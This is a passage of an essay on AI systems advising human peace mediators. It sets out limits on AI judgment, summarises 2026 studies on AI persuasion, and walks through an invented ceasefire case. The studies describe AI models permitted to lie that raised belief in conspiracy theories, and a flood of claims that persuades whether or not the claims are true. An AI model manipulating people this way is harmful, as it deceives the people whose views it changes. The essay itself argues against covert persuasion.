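The AI should therefore only provide analysis on whether a party is a spoiler. The human mediator can decide who sits at the table. A formal judgment that a party's demands are illegitimate also needs government support because, as Stedman points out, a UN envoy's rulings are credible only if member states back them. A colleague who has not worked on the talks should review the evidence, and the accused party should be able to answer it unless disclosing it would endanger a source.

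The AI could do two things by itself: hold back one of its own messages if sending it might get someone hurt, and pass on a warning of an imminent attack. Holding back a message may cause a harmful delay, and some warnings will be false alarms, but a human can correct either mistake much more easily than a wrongful expulsion.

### May the AI try to persuade a party's followers?

When leaders refuse to settle, an AI mediator could go around them and talk to their fighters and supporters. Recent models are very good at changing people's minds, at least for a while. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions, with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

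The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

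In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

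Neither experiment studied armed groups. A fighter who changes sides may face execution, or have family in territory the movement controls. Even in ordinary politics, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies as it does in them.

A mediator should rule out hidden persuasion. It would probably achieve little, and a party that discovered it could fairly say that the mediator was working against that party.

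Open persuasion is harder to rule out. Leaders may lie about the terms on offer to their followers, who suffer most of the deaths. The UN's radio station in Cambodia countered Khmer Rouge propaganda, but the UN was a custodian there and had troops. A mediator who turned fighters against their commanders would probably lose the commanders' consent, and might split the movement into factions that no agreement could bind. The UN advises mediators to encourage the parties to consult their own rank and file. It also advises mediators to make sure that the other negotiating parties know whom the mediator is talking to.

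Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI mediator could stay clear of manipulation by publishing the terms, answering questions about them and correcting false statements about the text. It should give everyone the same answers and say who operates it. It should not urge anyone to desert or to overthrow a leader.

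If the AI argues for a settlement, it should say so, even though this makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such disclosure on 60 British policy issues and estimated that it reduced persuasion on every one. The AI's instructions should also explicitly require accuracy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models with permission to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead. Short answers with sources would also help, since a large number of claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true.

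### An invented case

The case below is made up, and the advice in it is reasoning from the evidence. Nobody has tested it.

A government and a rebel group, the Lake Movement, have signed a ceasefire, but another group, the Hill Army, refuses to sign. An AI system advises the human mediator. It sends the three parties only messages that the mediator has approved, but it can answer anyone's questions about the published text. All three parties know this, and the law allows contact with them.

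| Stage | Message to the government | Message to the Lake Movement | Message to the Hill Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The Hill Army has not signed, and the mediator is asking why | The same | Which clauses do you reject, and what would have to change? |
| **Complaint** | Would you move these guns if monitors checked every side's steps? | The monitors would protect your camps too | If the guns move, will you leave the villages you took in March? |
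| **Bombing** | Please leave the site untouched. Nobody has established who did this | The same, with details of the protection available | The same, and in private: where was this unit, and who commands it? |
| **Going on without the Hill Army** | Your promises still hold, and this decision does not authorise an offensive | What the peacekeepers can and cannot protect | What you would have to do to join, and how to challenge the evidence |

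#### The refusal

The Hill Army sends one line saying it will not sign. The AI records the wording, date and sender, and lists the group as a rejecting party. The group may be afraid to disarm, want better terms, or earn too much from a gold mine to stop fighting. It may resent a draft others wrote without it, or its leaders may disagree among themselves.

The AI tells the mediator that one line isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also points out that nobody consulted the Hill Army about the camps where its soldiers would disarm. The AI hasn't yet judged the group's aims, so it has no judgment to reverse.

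#### The complaint

The Hill Army replies that two of its three camps are within range of government artillery. The AI checks this on a map and records the complaint as confirmed. It now treats fear as the most likely explanation but doesn't rule out the others, because a party planning an offensive could also make a true complaint.

The AI suggests that the mediator ask the Hill Army's permission to raise the matter, then propose an exchange. The government would pull back its guns, monitors from a neighbouring country would arrive, and the Hill Army would leave four villages it seized in March. Giving up the villages would hamper the Hill Army's ability to attack more than its ability to defend itself.

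If the government won't move its guns, the Hill Army's refusal is weak evidence of its aims, and the mediator should examine the government's aims more closely. If the government moves its guns and the monitors arrive, but the Hill Army stays in the villages, fear becomes a less likely explanation.

#### The bombing

The guns move and the monitors arrive, but the Hill Army stays where it is. Then a bomb kills 14 people at a Lake Movement camp, and the government blames the Hill Army. The AI records the bombing as confirmed and the accusation as unverified. The Hill Army's leaders may have ordered the attack, one of its commanders may have acted alone, or someone else may have carried it out to get the Hill Army blamed.

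An informant mentions a second bomb. The AI immediately sends this report, marked "unverified", to the mediator and the monitors so that they can clear the camp. It advises the mediator to propose a joint investigation and to accuse no one publicly. If the Hill Army's leaders arrest the bombers at some risk to themselves, that would count in their favour.

Three weeks later, investigators trace the explosives to a Hill Army depot. Two prisoners, questioned separately, name the same commander, whom the leaders have since promoted. The AI tells the mediator that the evidence now fits Stedman's definition of a spoiler, but it does not say whether the Hill Army is a limited, greedy or total spoiler. It also gives the best case against this conclusion, which is that the prisoners are in government custody and may have said what their guards wanted to hear, and that the leaders may have planned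 the promotion before the attack.

#### Going on without the Hill Army

The mediator has an outside colleague review the evidence, hears the Hill Army's answer and consults the governments that support the talks. They are inclined to go on without the Hill Army. The AI checks the agreement clause by clause and finds that the only supply road to the Lake Movement's camps runs through Hill Army territory. It advises the mediator to wait until someone can protect the road or open another. A neighbouring state sends peacekeepers, and the mediator decides to proceed.

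The Hill Army can still join if it leaves the villages, accepts unannounced inspections and removes the commander. The government can't veto any of these steps. The mediator reviews the decision every month, even if nobody asks. If it turns out that the guards tortured the prisoners, the mediator reopens the case, and the AI lists everyone who received the accusation so that the mediator can send each of them a correction.

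A Hill Army fighter then writes to ask whether leaving the army would lead to prison. The AI quotes the amnesty clause, says which crimes it doesn't cover and explains how to reach someone who can arrange protection. It doesn't urge the fighter to leave or give the fighter's name to any of the armies.
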